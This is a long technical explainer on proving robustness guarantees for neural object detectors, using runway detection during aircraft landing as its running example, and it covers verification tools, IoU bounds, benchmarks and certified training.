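# Training Neural Networks to Detect and Locate Objects with Provable Guarantees

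## What a guarantee on detection and location would have to say

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, one around each object it finds, each with a class (such as "runway" or "pedestrian") and a confidence score. Driverless cars, trains and aircraft can use detectors to find what lies ahead, and many of these systems must also work out the vehicle's position relative to the object. Engineers usually judge such networks by their accuracy on a set of test images. A provable guarantee is stronger because it is a mathematical proof that the network's answer stays correct, or within a stated error, over a whole set of situations, including ones nobody has tested.

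### A runway, a camera and a dataset

The running example is an aircraft landing on a runway. Runways are flat, fixed in place and carry standardised markings, which makes them close to a best case for detection. Airliners can already land automatically, but according to *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and it reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour. So in practice, pilots use it only in bad weather. When visibility is good, the pilot still has to see the runway before reaching a set distance from it. A camera could take over part of that job, particularly if airlines one day fly with a single pilot.

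Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, describe how such a system would work, following a design by the company Daedalean. An object detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. Another network locates features inside the crop, typically the runway's four corners. The last stage computes the aircraft's position from the corners, and it can use ordinary geometry with no learning. If the box is wrong, the corner locations and the computed position will be wrong too.

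LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is the public dataset behind much of the research on guarantees for this task. The 2023 version has 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways, which Ducoffe and colleagues rendered with Google Earth Studio. The test set has only 103 real frames, which the team took from landing videos and labelled by hand. Preparing real footage this way takes far more work than rendering images. Bougacha and colleagues enlarged the dataset to about 110,000 images covering 260 airports, all rendered from virtual globes and flight simulators.

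Both versions include a written operating domain, which defines the places, weather, lighting and distances in which the system has to work. In the 2026 version, the aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the runway threshold, at most 3 degrees to either side of the centreline, and in clear weather. Its height, pitch, roll and yaw are also limited. For a proof, this boundary matters more than extra images, because nobody can prove anything about "all landings" without first defining that set.

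### From the image to a box

SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) and YOLO (You Only Look Once) are the two detector families that come up most often in this field. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that SSD and the earlier YOLO versions share.

The image first passes through the backbone, a long stack of layers that turns pixels into grids of numbers. Each cell of a grid summarises one patch of the image. SSD uses six grids, from fine to coarse, to suit both small and large objects. Each cell has a few anchor boxes, which are fixed templates of various shapes. For each anchor, the network outputs four offsets, plus raw scores for class and confidence, and a fixed formula then builds a box from the anchor and its offsets. Two offsets shift the centre, and the other two rescale the width and height, usually through an exponential. For example, if an anchor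 is 80 pixels wide and its width offset is 0.22, the box is 80 × e^0.22, or about 100, pixels wide.

This leaves many candidate boxes, sometimes thousands per image, and many of them overlap. Each has a confidence score, often the probability that the box contains any object multiplied by the probability of the class. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The software also drops boxes whose score is too low. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that the confidence score often over- or understates the real uncertainty.

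NMS complicates proofs because the final box can jump from one candidate to another even when every number inside the network changes only slightly. For example, if the two best candidates score 0.81 and 0.80, a change in the image that moves either score by 0.02 can swap their ranking.

For an image with one object, Brückner and colleagues count the detection as correct if exactly one box is left at the end, its class is right with a high enough score, and it overlaps the true box well enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 10 pixels sideways. The boxes share 90 × 40 = 3,600 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000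 − 3,600 = 4,400, so the IoU is 3,600/4,400 ≈ 0.82.

Many benchmarks accept an IoU of 0.5. The same prediction could slide 33 pixels, a third of the runway's width in the image, and still pass. A much smaller shift can cause problems for landing. Each side of a tight box touches at least one corner of the runway, so even the 10-pixel shift cuts a corner out of the crop, and Zouzou and colleagues point out that pose estimation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. A prediction with a margin of 10 pixels on every side would keep all four corners, yet its IoU is only 4,000/7,200 = 0.56. Because a guarantee on IoU alone is not quite enough for landing, Zouzou and colleagues also require the prediction to contain the whole true box.

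### From a box to a pose

Four numbers in pixels describe a box, and six numbers describe a camera's pose: three for its position relative to the object and three for its orientation (roll, pitch and yaw).

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses the pinhole camera model in its proofs to connect the pose to the image. The model first rotates and shifts each point of the runway into the camera's own coordinates (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance along the camera's axis. The point then lands at the pixel (f·X/Z + w/2, f·Y/Z + h/2), where f is the focal length in pixels and w and h are the width and height of the image. Pose estimation has to run this short calculation backwards, and the division by Z makes the result sensitive to small errors in the image at long range.

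A detector can produce an excellent box, even a certified one, and still leave the aircraft's position quite uncertain. An image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, as in one example scenario in LARD 2.0, has a focal length of about 887 pixels. A runway 45 metres wide then spans about 6.7 pixels from 6,000 metres away and about 143 pixels from 280 metres. Someone who judged the distance from that width alone, and misread it by one pixel, would be wrong by roughly 800 metres or more at 6,000 metres and by about 2 metres at 280 metres. Real systems use all four corners and should do better, but Ducoffe and colleagues list sensitivity in the position estimate as a drawback of working from corners.

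### Small changes, large errors

Someone with access to a neural network that processes images can compute a tiny change to an image that makes the output badly wrong. The change can make a detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or assign the wrong class. It can also leave the object detected but move the box. Brückner and colleagues show a runway image on which such a change reduced the IoU of a YOLOv3 detector from 0.89 to 0.11.

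*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a standard SSD detector trained on LARD. The score was mAP@50 (mean average precision), which is out of 100. It rewards finding the runways and penalises false boxes, and it counts a box as right if its IoU is at least 0.5. The detector scored 95.1 on clean test images. The team then took 1,000 of the images and searched for the most harmful change within a fixed budget. The score dropped to 16.0 when the aim was to make runways vanish, 4.3 when it was to create false ones, and 1.6 when it was to shift the boxes. The budget was so small that, spread evenly over a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it would alter each colour value by about a seventh of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. LARD has only one class, so it can't be used to test mislabelling, but on KITTI, a driving dataset with cars, cyclists and pedestrians,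 a mislabelling attack lowered the same kind of detector's score from 79.8 to 34.8.

The 95.1 could not have shown this, because a test set is a finite sample and each image in it is surrounded by a continuum of slightly different images. A detector can be right on every sampled image and wrong on some close neighbour of nearly all of them. For most flights, it seems fair to assume that nobody will tamper with the pixels of the aircraft's camera and that ordinary noise is very unlikely to produce the worst case. But that reasoning still relies on luck and gives no estimate of how often the detector would fail.

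Test scores can also overstate how accurately a detector locates objects. One YOLOv8 detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained scored 0.967 out of 1 when a detection needed an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, but 0.812 when it needed 0.75.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Guarantees in this field differ mainly in what comes after the words "for every".

A per-image guarantee covers every altered version of one image. It starts from an image whose true box the tester knows, and from a perturbation set around it, for instance all images in which no pixel value differs by more than some ε, or all brightness shifts up to a limit. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, whose method later took the name VerifIoU, write the property as a worst case:

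minimum of IoU(predicted box, true box) over the perturbation set ≥ t,

where t is the required overlap. A computed proof of such a property is a certificate. It applies to that image alone. The next frame of the same landing needs a certificate of its own, and in flight there is no true box to compare with. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the network is correct and provably stays correct. That figure is once more a statistic about a test set, if a much more demanding one.

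A pose-region guarantee covers every camera pose in a region. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, put it like this: for every pose ξ in the region, the estimate ξ̂ that the network computes from the resulting image satisfies

‖ξ − ξ̂‖ ≤ ε_bound,

where the norm has to weigh metres against degrees in some sensible way. This is much closer to what a pilot would want, because it covers views that nobody has ever rendered or photographed. The conditions are strict, however. The object must be flat, of known shape and fully visible, the camera calibrated, and the image binary, with each pixel either on or off. The number of wrong pixels must stay under a limit. Poses that produce the same image must also lie close together (a property called identifiability), since otherwise no method could tell them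 apart. Ladner and colleagues work towards a related result, a set of poses, computed from a single image, that is certain to contain the true one. The set of all poses would do that trivially, so the smaller the set the better.

A statistical guarantee covers a stated share of future images. Zouzou and colleagues get theirs from conformal prediction, which widens each predicted box by a margin calculated from held-out images, so that the widened box contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method works with any detector and needs no model of the camera, but the future images must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means roughly that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. The guarantee also doesn't identify which images fall in the other 10%, so it would still hold if all the failures occurred on approaches into a low sun.

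Guarantees that involve a proof over a whole set depend heavily on the verifier, the program that looks for the proof. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. These guarantees can do without completeness but not soundness, because a certificate from an unsound verifier is only evidence, like a test result, rather than proof.

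Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They calculate a conservative bound on the worst case rather than its exact value. Suppose the requirement is an IoU of 0.50 and the true worst case is 0.60, but the verifier can only show that the IoU never falls below 0.45. It must then answer "unknown", although the property holds. The tool by Brückner and colleagues can also answer "unknown". It becomes complete only when combined with a search that splits the problem into smaller pieces until the bounds are tight enough, which can take minutes per image. An attack can prove that the property fails, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove anything.

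### The open question

A network may therefore be robust even though a verifier cannot prove it, because the bounds on its output are too loose. Certified training tries to make networks easier to certify by training them on an upper bound of the worst-case loss. Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers, and it is much less clear how well it works on detectors. Cohen and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by naming certified training for object detection as an open question.

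More than two years later, in July 2026, Lébé and colleagues wrote that certified defences for detection were still at an early stage. Their own detector limits how strongly the network can react to a change in the image, but it comes without certificates. They attribute the difficulty to the form of a detector's output, which is a varying number of boxes with scores and coordinates rather than the single label a classifier returns. A certificate for that output has to remain valid through thresholding, matching and NMS.

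There has been a little progress since 2024. Ashutosh Nirala and Soumalya Sarkar trained and certified a runway detector in 2025 on 128 by 128 pixel crops from LARD, though Lébé and colleagues count their method among those that don't yet extend to large models and datasets. Brückner and colleagues verified bigger detectors, but with ordinary training and one object per image. Both results concern the bounding box. Santa Cruz and colleagues certify detection and pose together, but for binary images of a known flat shape. It is still unclear whether anyone can train a network to do the same on ordinary colour images from a real camera over a real airport.

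## Proving that a trained detector keeps its box

The most direct way to get a certificate is to start with an already trained detector. Its weights are fixed, so a verifier only has to bound how much the network's raw output can change over the perturbation set, then check whether the box can move far enough to fail.

### Limits for every number in the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that needs the least computation. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. For example, a neuron might subtract the value of a second pixel from that of a first. The first pixel is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, and each can rise or fall by up to 0.1. The difference is smallest when the first pixel is at its lowest and the second at its highest, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and largest in the opposite case, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. IBP therefore passes the interval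 from 0 to 0.4 on to the next layer.

If the two pixels vary independently, that interval is exact. But a change in brightness shifts both pixels by the same amount, so their difference stays at 0.2. IBP still gives 0 to 0.4, because it bounds each pixel separately and ignores that they move together. From the second layer on, this happens with every kind of perturbation, since the neurons there all depend on the same pixels. The extra width grows with each layer. When Cohen and colleagues used plain IBP on small box-predicting networks, they could not certify any boxes.

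Linear relaxation keeps the link between pixels by carrying formulas instead of numbers. If b is the change in brightness, the pixels are 0.6 + b and 0.4 + b, and subtracting one formula from the other gives exactly 0.2. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so its graph has a bend. To keep the formulas linear, a verifier has to enclose that bend between two straight lines, which makes the limits looser. If a neuron's sum lies between −1 and 3, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, so it allows an output of 0.75 where the sum is 0, although the true output there is 0. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, traces the formulas from the output back to the image. Its limits are much tighter than those of IBP, but it needs such a backward pass for every layer whose limits it computes, which takes time and memory.

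When the limits are still too loose, branch-and-bound splits the problem and bounds each piece separately. It can split a neuron at its bend, into one case where the sum is negative and one where it is positive. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so there is no slack. If the property holds in both cases, it holds overall. If either case stays undecided, the verifier splits another neuron. Splitting thirty neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Some perturbations, such as a brightness change, are a single number however many pixels the image has, so a verifier can save time by cutting that number's range into short pieces instead of splitting neurons.

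Memory can be a problem for large networks even before any splitting. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO network that takes colour images of 640 by 640 pixels.

### From uncertain edges to a worst-case IoU

Suppose the verifier has shown that each edge of the predicted box lies within 5 pixels of the true edge. The true box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high. The remaining task is to find the lowest IoU these bounds allow.

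One approach applies interval arithmetic to the parts of the formula, IoU = S/(T + P − S), where S is the shared area, P the area of the predicted box and T = 4,000 the area of the true one. The smallest possible prediction is 90 by 30 pixels and the largest 110 by 50, so P lies between 2,700 and 5,500. S lies between 2,700 and 4,000. A safe lower limit combines the smallest S with the largest P:

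2,700/(4,000 + 5,500 − 2,700) = 2,700/6,800 ≈ 0.40.

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector gets no certificate, but no actual box has an IoU this low. The calculation combines a shared area of 2,700, which requires all four edges to move inwards, with a predicted area of 5,500, which requires them all to move outwards. The same method gives an upper limit of 4,000/2,700 ≈ 1.48, although IoU can't exceed 1. The real worst case is the 90 by 30 box, which lies entirely inside the true one. Its IoU is 2,700/4,000 = 0.675, so the detector passes.

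VerifIoU, the method by Cohen and colleagues, finds this exact minimum with little computation. As long as the boxes overlap, moving one edge towards its true position raises the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. The best box therefore has every edge as close to its true position as the limits allow, and the worst has every edge at one end of its range. With four edges and two possible ends for each, there are 16 boxes to check. If the limits are so wide that the left edge could reach the right one, the box can shrink to nothing and the minimum is 0.

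The team compared the two approaches on 40 synthetic LARD images of a Reykjavík airport, at 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel value could change independently by up to 0.0004, which is about a tenth of one brightness step if values run from 0 to 1. With CROWN's limits on the edges and a required IoU of 0.5, bounding the parts separately certified 25.0% of the boxes, while computing the exact minimum certified 97.2%. Doubling the allowed change to 0.0008 reduced these rates to 0% and 27.8%. The exact method took slightly longer, but the difference was negligible compared with the time CROWN needed for the network.

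Uniform brightness changes were easier to certify than noise. At a brightness change of 0.008, ten times the larger noise level, VerifIoU certified 66.7% of the boxes. Certification was harder at a distance. On one simulated approach, a brightness change of 0.002 left a guaranteed IoU of 0.34 in one of the frames far from the runway. Part of the reason is that an error of a given size lowers the IoU more when the box is small. Some true boxes in these images covered only 70 pixels, and if such a box measures 10 by 7, an uncertainty of one pixel per edge lowers the worst-case IoU to 40/70 ≈ 0.57.

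In 2024, Avraham Raviv and colleagues instead wrote the IoU formula as extra layers at the end of the network, so that an existing verifier could process both in one pass. According to Brückner and colleagues, this makes the bounds loose at the minimum, maximum and division operations. Both groups worked with simple networks that output four coordinates for a single object, with no anchor boxes and no choice between candidates.

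### Offsets instead of edges

SSD and YOLO output offsets from an anchor box, not edges. A verifier can convert limits on the offsets into limits on the edges and then use VerifIoU, but the conversion loses precision the same way intervals do inside the network.

For the same true box, suppose the offset limits let the predicted centre move by 3 pixels in each direction and the width and height change by 4 pixels each. Half of any change in width or height shows up on each side, so every edge can move by 3 + 2 = 5 pixels. VerifIoU would again return 0.675, the IoU of a 90 by 30 box. But the network can't produce that box, because the predicted width never falls below 96 pixels. The real worst case is a 96 by 36 box displaced by 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which has an IoU of about 0.80.

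IoUCert, the tool by Brückner and colleagues, avoids this loss by changing coordinates. Each offset sets the centre, width or height through a strictly increasing function, so limits on the offsets translate exactly into limits on those quantities. Nobody has to enclose the exponential between straight lines. For the left edge z₀ and the right edge z₂, the limits read

L₁ ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ U₁ and L₂ ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ U₂,

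because the sum of the edges is twice the centre and their difference is the width. On a graph with z₀ on one axis and z₂ on the other, these limits enclose a tilted rectangle. Separate limits on the two edges would enclose a larger, upright one around it. The top and bottom edges have a graph of their own.

The lowest and highest IoU over this region can only occur at a few points. Inside the region, moving some edge slightly always raises or lowers the IoU, unless the predicted edges coincide with true ones. Along a border, the IoU stays constant, only rises or only falls between the places where a predicted edge crosses a true one. That leaves 13 candidates on each graph: the 4 corners of the rectangle, 8 points where its borders meet the positions of the true edges, and the point where both edges are exactly right. Combining the two graphs gives 13 × 13 = 169 candidate boxes for every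 network. The program discards those that violate the limits, computes the IoU of the rest and keeps the smallest and largest values.

But a detector has many anchors, and a perturbation can change which one scores highest. IoUCert therefore keeps every box whose highest possible score reaches the best guaranteed score of any box. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could come first, but a box that never exceeds 0.65 can't. IoUCert certifies the image only if all the boxes it keeps have the right class, a sufficient score and an acceptable worst-case IoU. If some pass and others don't, branch-and-bound splits the problem further.

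This procedure replaces NMS with a simpler rule that keeps only the highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses nothing when there is a single object, because NMS always keeps that box too. That seems slightly overstated, since ordinary NMS can also keep a second box elsewhere in the image, and a certificate for the top box doesn't rule out such a false runway detection.

### What IoUCert could prove

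Brückner and colleagues tested four detectors, each on 50 images that it already handled correctly. The SSD model has 11.3 million parameters and the two YOLOv3-tiny models have 8.7 million each. All three detect runways in LARD images. The fourth, a reduced YOLOv2, detects everyday objects. The table shows how many of the 50 images they certified against brightness changes up to each of three limits, with the mean time per image in brackets.

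| Detector | Image size | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 128 × 128 | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) | 0 (222 s) |
| Reduced YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 | 47 (24 s) | 28 (39 s) | 4 (10 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 64 × 64 | 50 (20 s) | 50 (56 s) | 47 (90 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) | 40 (593 s) |

For nearly all the images without a certificate, the tool showed that the detector fails. Only three, all for SSD at 0.5, timed out. Contrast changes were easier for SSD, with 30 images certified at 0.3. Motion blur hardly affected YOLOv3-tiny. At full strength, the 128-pixel model kept at least 44 of 50 certificates in each of four blur directions. That model is more accurate than the 64-pixel one, with an mAP@50 of 98.8 against 86.6, but it lost its brightness certificates sooner.

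The new IoU limits had little effect on running time. On SSD they were more than 50% tighter than VerifIoU's, but the total running time changed by at most about 5% in either direction on both models the team compared. Branch-and-bound makes up for looser limits by splitting a little more. For SSD at a brightness limit of 0.1, the tighter limits reduced the average number of branches only from 2,103 to 2,027, and each branch took slightly longer to evaluate.

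Changing the networks' pooling layers mattered far more. These layers shrink a grid by summarising small blocks of cells, and the detectors normally keep the largest value in each block. Taking a maximum is nonlinear, so the verifier has to relax it. The team instead trained its SSD and YOLOv3 models with average pooling, which is linear and needs no relaxation. At a brightness limit of 0.3, it certified all 50 images for the 64-pixel YOLOv3-tiny, in under a minute each on average. With max pooling, it certified 15, found failures on 2 and ran out of time on 33, and the mean time rose to 27 minutes. Switching to average pooling barely reduced accuracy, with mAP@50 falling from 86.9 to 86.6. The design of a network can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds, and training a network on its worst-case bounds goes further in making it easier to verify.

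YOLOv3 uses the LeakyReLU activation function, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Earlier tools enclosed this function between two lines and always used the same slope for the lower one. Brückner and colleagues choose the slope that minimizes the area between the lines. For a neuron whose sum lies between −2 and 5, with negative values shrunk to a tenth, this reduces the area from 15.75 to 6.3.

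Brückner and colleagues certify recognisable SSD and YOLO detectors, which earlier tools could not do, but only under narrow conditions. Every image is tiny and contains one object, and for the 64-pixel model they cropped the images so that the runway measured at least 10 pixels. The perturbations also have very few parameters. Brightness, contrast and blur change the whole image together, while the attacks that reduced the performance of Lébé and colleagues' LARD detector to near zero changed every pixel separately. Brückner and colleagues report no results against such pixel-by-pixel changes, and their perturbations do not include small camera movements, which shift the runway in the image.

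Brückner and colleagues regard two features of some newer detectors as very hard for current verifiers. One is attention layers, which multiply quantities that each depend on the image, so uncertainty in one factor magnifies uncertainty in the other. The other is predicting boxes without anchors, because IoUCert's change of coordinates relies on the anchor formula. Even in image classification, the attention networks that researchers use to test verifiers are small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe two such networks with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

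### NMS, and a guarantee with exceptions

Currently, only methods that give up certainty can handle full-size detectors. Liu and colleagues wanted to show that small random noise does not make an object disappear from the final output, after NMS. They tested unmodified medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 everyday photographs containing more than 520 objects.

The method first estimates the range of each network output by sampling. The network processes 30,000 randomly perturbed versions of an image, and the program records the largest deviation of each output. It then scales these ranges to cover the outputs from another 5,000 versions as well. Statistical theory implies, with high confidence, that about 99% of random perturbations produce outputs inside the scaled ranges.

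The NMS step that follows is a proof covering every combination of outputs inside those ranges. The program looks for a box that always has the right class, a sufficient score and enough overlap with the true object. NMS might still delete this box in favour of a higher-scoring neighbour, so the program also checks that any neighbour that could replace it overlaps the object well enough. If so, either the box or an acceptable replacement survives. This argument handles several objects in one image, which IoUCert cannot do.

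If the check fails for some combination of outputs, the program takes more samples to estimate whether the network's outputs ever come close to that combination. If they don't, the program removes a ball around the combination from the allowed region and repeats the check. One such round, with 37,000 samples in total, guarantees with 98% confidence that the object disappears under at most 2% of the random perturbations.

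Brückner and colleagues object that these certificates are unsound, even for small models. They are right by the strict definition, since the method can certify an object even when some perturbation makes it disappear. When Liu and colleagues tried a million random perturbations, up to 1.4% of the certified detections for a given model were not robust. But Liu and colleagues state plainly that sampling cannot give deterministic guarantees. They make a claim only about a share of random perturbations, and the results are consistent with it.

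The more serious problem is that the claim covers very little. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has over 1.2 million colour values. Random changes to so many values largely cancel out, and 37,000 samples will almost never include the one pattern that an attacker would compute. Even for harmless noise, 2% is a lot, because at 30 frames per second, with fresh noise in every frame, the certificate would permit a missed object more than once every two seconds. The guarantee on location is also weak, because the certified IoU was on average about 0.4 to 0.5 below the lowest IoU that an attack could produce. The NMS argument is the part most worth keeping, because it would work just as well with proven output ranges, if anyone could compute them for a network of this size.

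### The competition benchmark

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers run on the same problems and comparable hardware. Its YOLO benchmark, with 72 problems, is the field's standard test for detectors. Thirteen tools competed in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks, including YOLO. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, solved 3,164 of them. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

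Those totals tell us little about detection, because the YOLO property requires so little. The network is a reduced YOLOv2 of the kind Brückner and colleagues used, with a much smaller backbone than the original. It divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes in each, 845 in all. A tool has to show that, for every allowed perturbation, at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence. The property does not cover the IoU, the competition between boxes or NMS. A detector could satisfy it even if its confident box moves off the object, or if a false box elsewhere scores higher.

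The competition also shows that a proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. The organisers penalise wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN received one such penalty and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. Rounding errors are harder to notice, and many verification methods ignore them by assuming exact arithmetic, which real networks don't use. The organisers eventually aim to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

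### From the box to the corners

The landing system also needs a certificate for locating the runway's corners. Panagiotis Kouvaros and colleagues verified a network that does this in 2023, and Cohen and colleagues compared its results with those of their own detector. The detector kept all its certificates up to a noise level of 0.0002, while the corner network did so only up to 0.00000001. If the smaller number is the limit for the whole chain, the chain would tolerate almost no noise.

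Such results may be more pessimistic than necessary. Luo and Liu (2026) point out in *From Decoupled to Coupled* that earlier methods verify each keypoint separately, although the next stage depends on all of them together. For example, with the camera from the LARD 2.0 scenario, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 40 pixels from a distance of 1,000 metres. If both near corners move 2 pixels to the right, the width and any distance estimate based on it stay the same. If they move 2 pixels apart in opposite directions, the width becomes 44 pixels and the estimate is about 90 metres too short. A joint requirement can allow the first error and forbid the second, for instance by letting each corner move up to 3 pixels sideways but the width change by at most 1. To guarantee the same limit on width by checking the corners separately, a verifier would have to confine each corner to a range about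 one pixel wide.

Luo and Liu study networks that produce one heatmap per keypoint, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the keypoint's location. Their method first computes a convex region containing all the heatmaps that the network could produce from the perturbed images. It then searches this region for a set of heatmaps whose peaks violate the joint requirement. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables encode which pixel is the peak. Four corners on heatmaps of 64 by 64 pixels would need 16,384 yes-or-no variables for this alone, so Luo and Liu also developed ways to shrink the problem. If the search finds no such set, the corners are certified. If it finds one, the result is "unknown", because the region also includes heatmaps that the network can't produce.

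In the experiments, joint verification certified a high share of cases, and it still worked under strict error limits where separate checks failed. But the perturbation set is again quite small. It consists of all the blends of one image with a chosen list of altered versions, so it covers a shadow or a smudge only if the list includes it.

Neither stage's certificate covers what happens when the two stages are joined. The corner network's certificate covers one particular crop and a set of changes to its pixels. If noise shifts the detector's box by a few pixels, the box may still be within the detector's certified limits, but the crop shifts too. The corner network may then receive an image outside the set its certificate covers. Comparing two noise levels, which Cohen and colleagues themselves call a naive combination, doesn't account for this shift.

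## Putting worst-case bounds into the training loss

Certified training computes bounds on the network's output at every training step and includes them in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. This adjusts the weights to make the detector easier to verify, whereas a verifier applied after ordinary training has to work with whatever weights that training produced.

### Estimating the worst case from below and from above

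Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss L(f_θ(x), y) over training images x with correct answers y. Robust training replaces each image with the worst member of its perturbation set B(x):

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

Aleksander Madry and colleagues posed the problem in this form in 2018. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would require that computation for every image in every pass through the data. Every practical method therefore approximates the maximum.

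Adversarial training runs an attack. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. The loss at the image it ends on, L_adv, belongs to a real member of the set, so the true maximum is at least that high. Certified training runs a fast, sound verifier instead and computes a loss L_ver that no member of the set can exceed:

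L_adv ≤ max L ≤ L_ver.

Reducing L_adv improves the network on the images the attack found, without guaranteeing anything about the others. Networks trained this way usually resist attacks well but remain hard to certify. L_ver is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss for a training image, and once training lowers it enough, the bound certifies the network on that image.

### One step of IBP training

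IBP is usually the verifier used here. For example, suppose an image of a runway has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and each can vary by up to ε = 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which measures contrast, and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which measures brightness. Its output is the margin m = b − 2a, the score for "runway" minus the score for "no runway", so the answer is right whenever m is positive. On the unchanged image, a = 0.2, b = 1.0 and m = 0.6.

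A linear layer with weights W turns a box of inputs with centre c and radius r into a box with centre Wc (plus the layer's constant terms) and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is then applied to the lower and upper limits separately. In the example, a lies between 0 and 0.4 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest margin these ranges allow combines the smallest b with the largest a, which gives 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. With two classes, the standard loss is ln(1 + e^−m), so L_ver = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The true worst case is m = 0.2, at pixel values 0.7 and 0.3, with a loss of 0.60, compared with 0.44 on the unchanged image.

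The bound consists of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so training software can differentiate it like any other output. In the formula for the lowest margin, the weight on a multiplies the upper limit 0.4, and the weight on b multiplies the lower limit 0.8. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves these weights from −2 to −1.98 and from 1 to 1.04, which raises the guaranteed margin from 0 to 0.04. The step also changes the first layer's weights. The upper limit of a is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), so training also directly penalizes large weights.

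With random initial weights, the boxes in a deep network are so wide that training on the full ε would be unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual remedy. After a few passes through the data with the ordinary loss, ε grows from 0 to its final value, exponentially for the first quarter of this ramp-up and linearly after that. An early version by Sven Gowal and colleagues also shifted the loss gradually from the ordinary one to the verified one:

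κ · L(f_θ(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L_ver, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

### Tighter bounds and smaller boxes

CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses IBP for the inner layers and a single backward pass of CROWN for the output. It then mixes the resulting limit on the margin with the plain IBP limit,

β · m_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β) · m_IBP,

and moves β towards 0 during the ramp-up, so that training ends on IBP. In the two-pixel example, neither neuron's sum falls below zero, so the backward pass has no bend to enclose and recovers the true worst margin of 0.2.

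SABR (Mark Müller and colleagues, 2023) keeps plain IBP but applies it to a smaller box. An attack first finds an adversarial image x_adv inside the perturbation set. The loss is then L_ver for a box of radius τε around that image, with τ below 1. With τ = 0.2, the box in the example has a radius of 0.02. Its centre is at 0.68 and 0.32, as close to the worst corner as it can be while the box stays inside the full set. IBP then gives a lowest margin of 0.16 instead of 0.

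MTL-IBP (Alessandro De Palma and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two estimates of the worst case directly:

α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

With α = 0.5 and an attack that finds the worst corner, the loss in the example is 0.65.

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't by itself prove that the network is robust. The final certificates are still sound because a separate, sound verifier checks the finished network. The loss only has to help training find weights that the verifier can certify.

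### Why loose bounds train well

Methods built on IBP have consistently produced better networks than methods that train on tighter bounds alone, even though IBP bounds are the loosest of the common ones. In 2022, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues argued that this is because tighter bounds depend on the weights in a more complicated way, which makes them harder to optimise with gradient descent.

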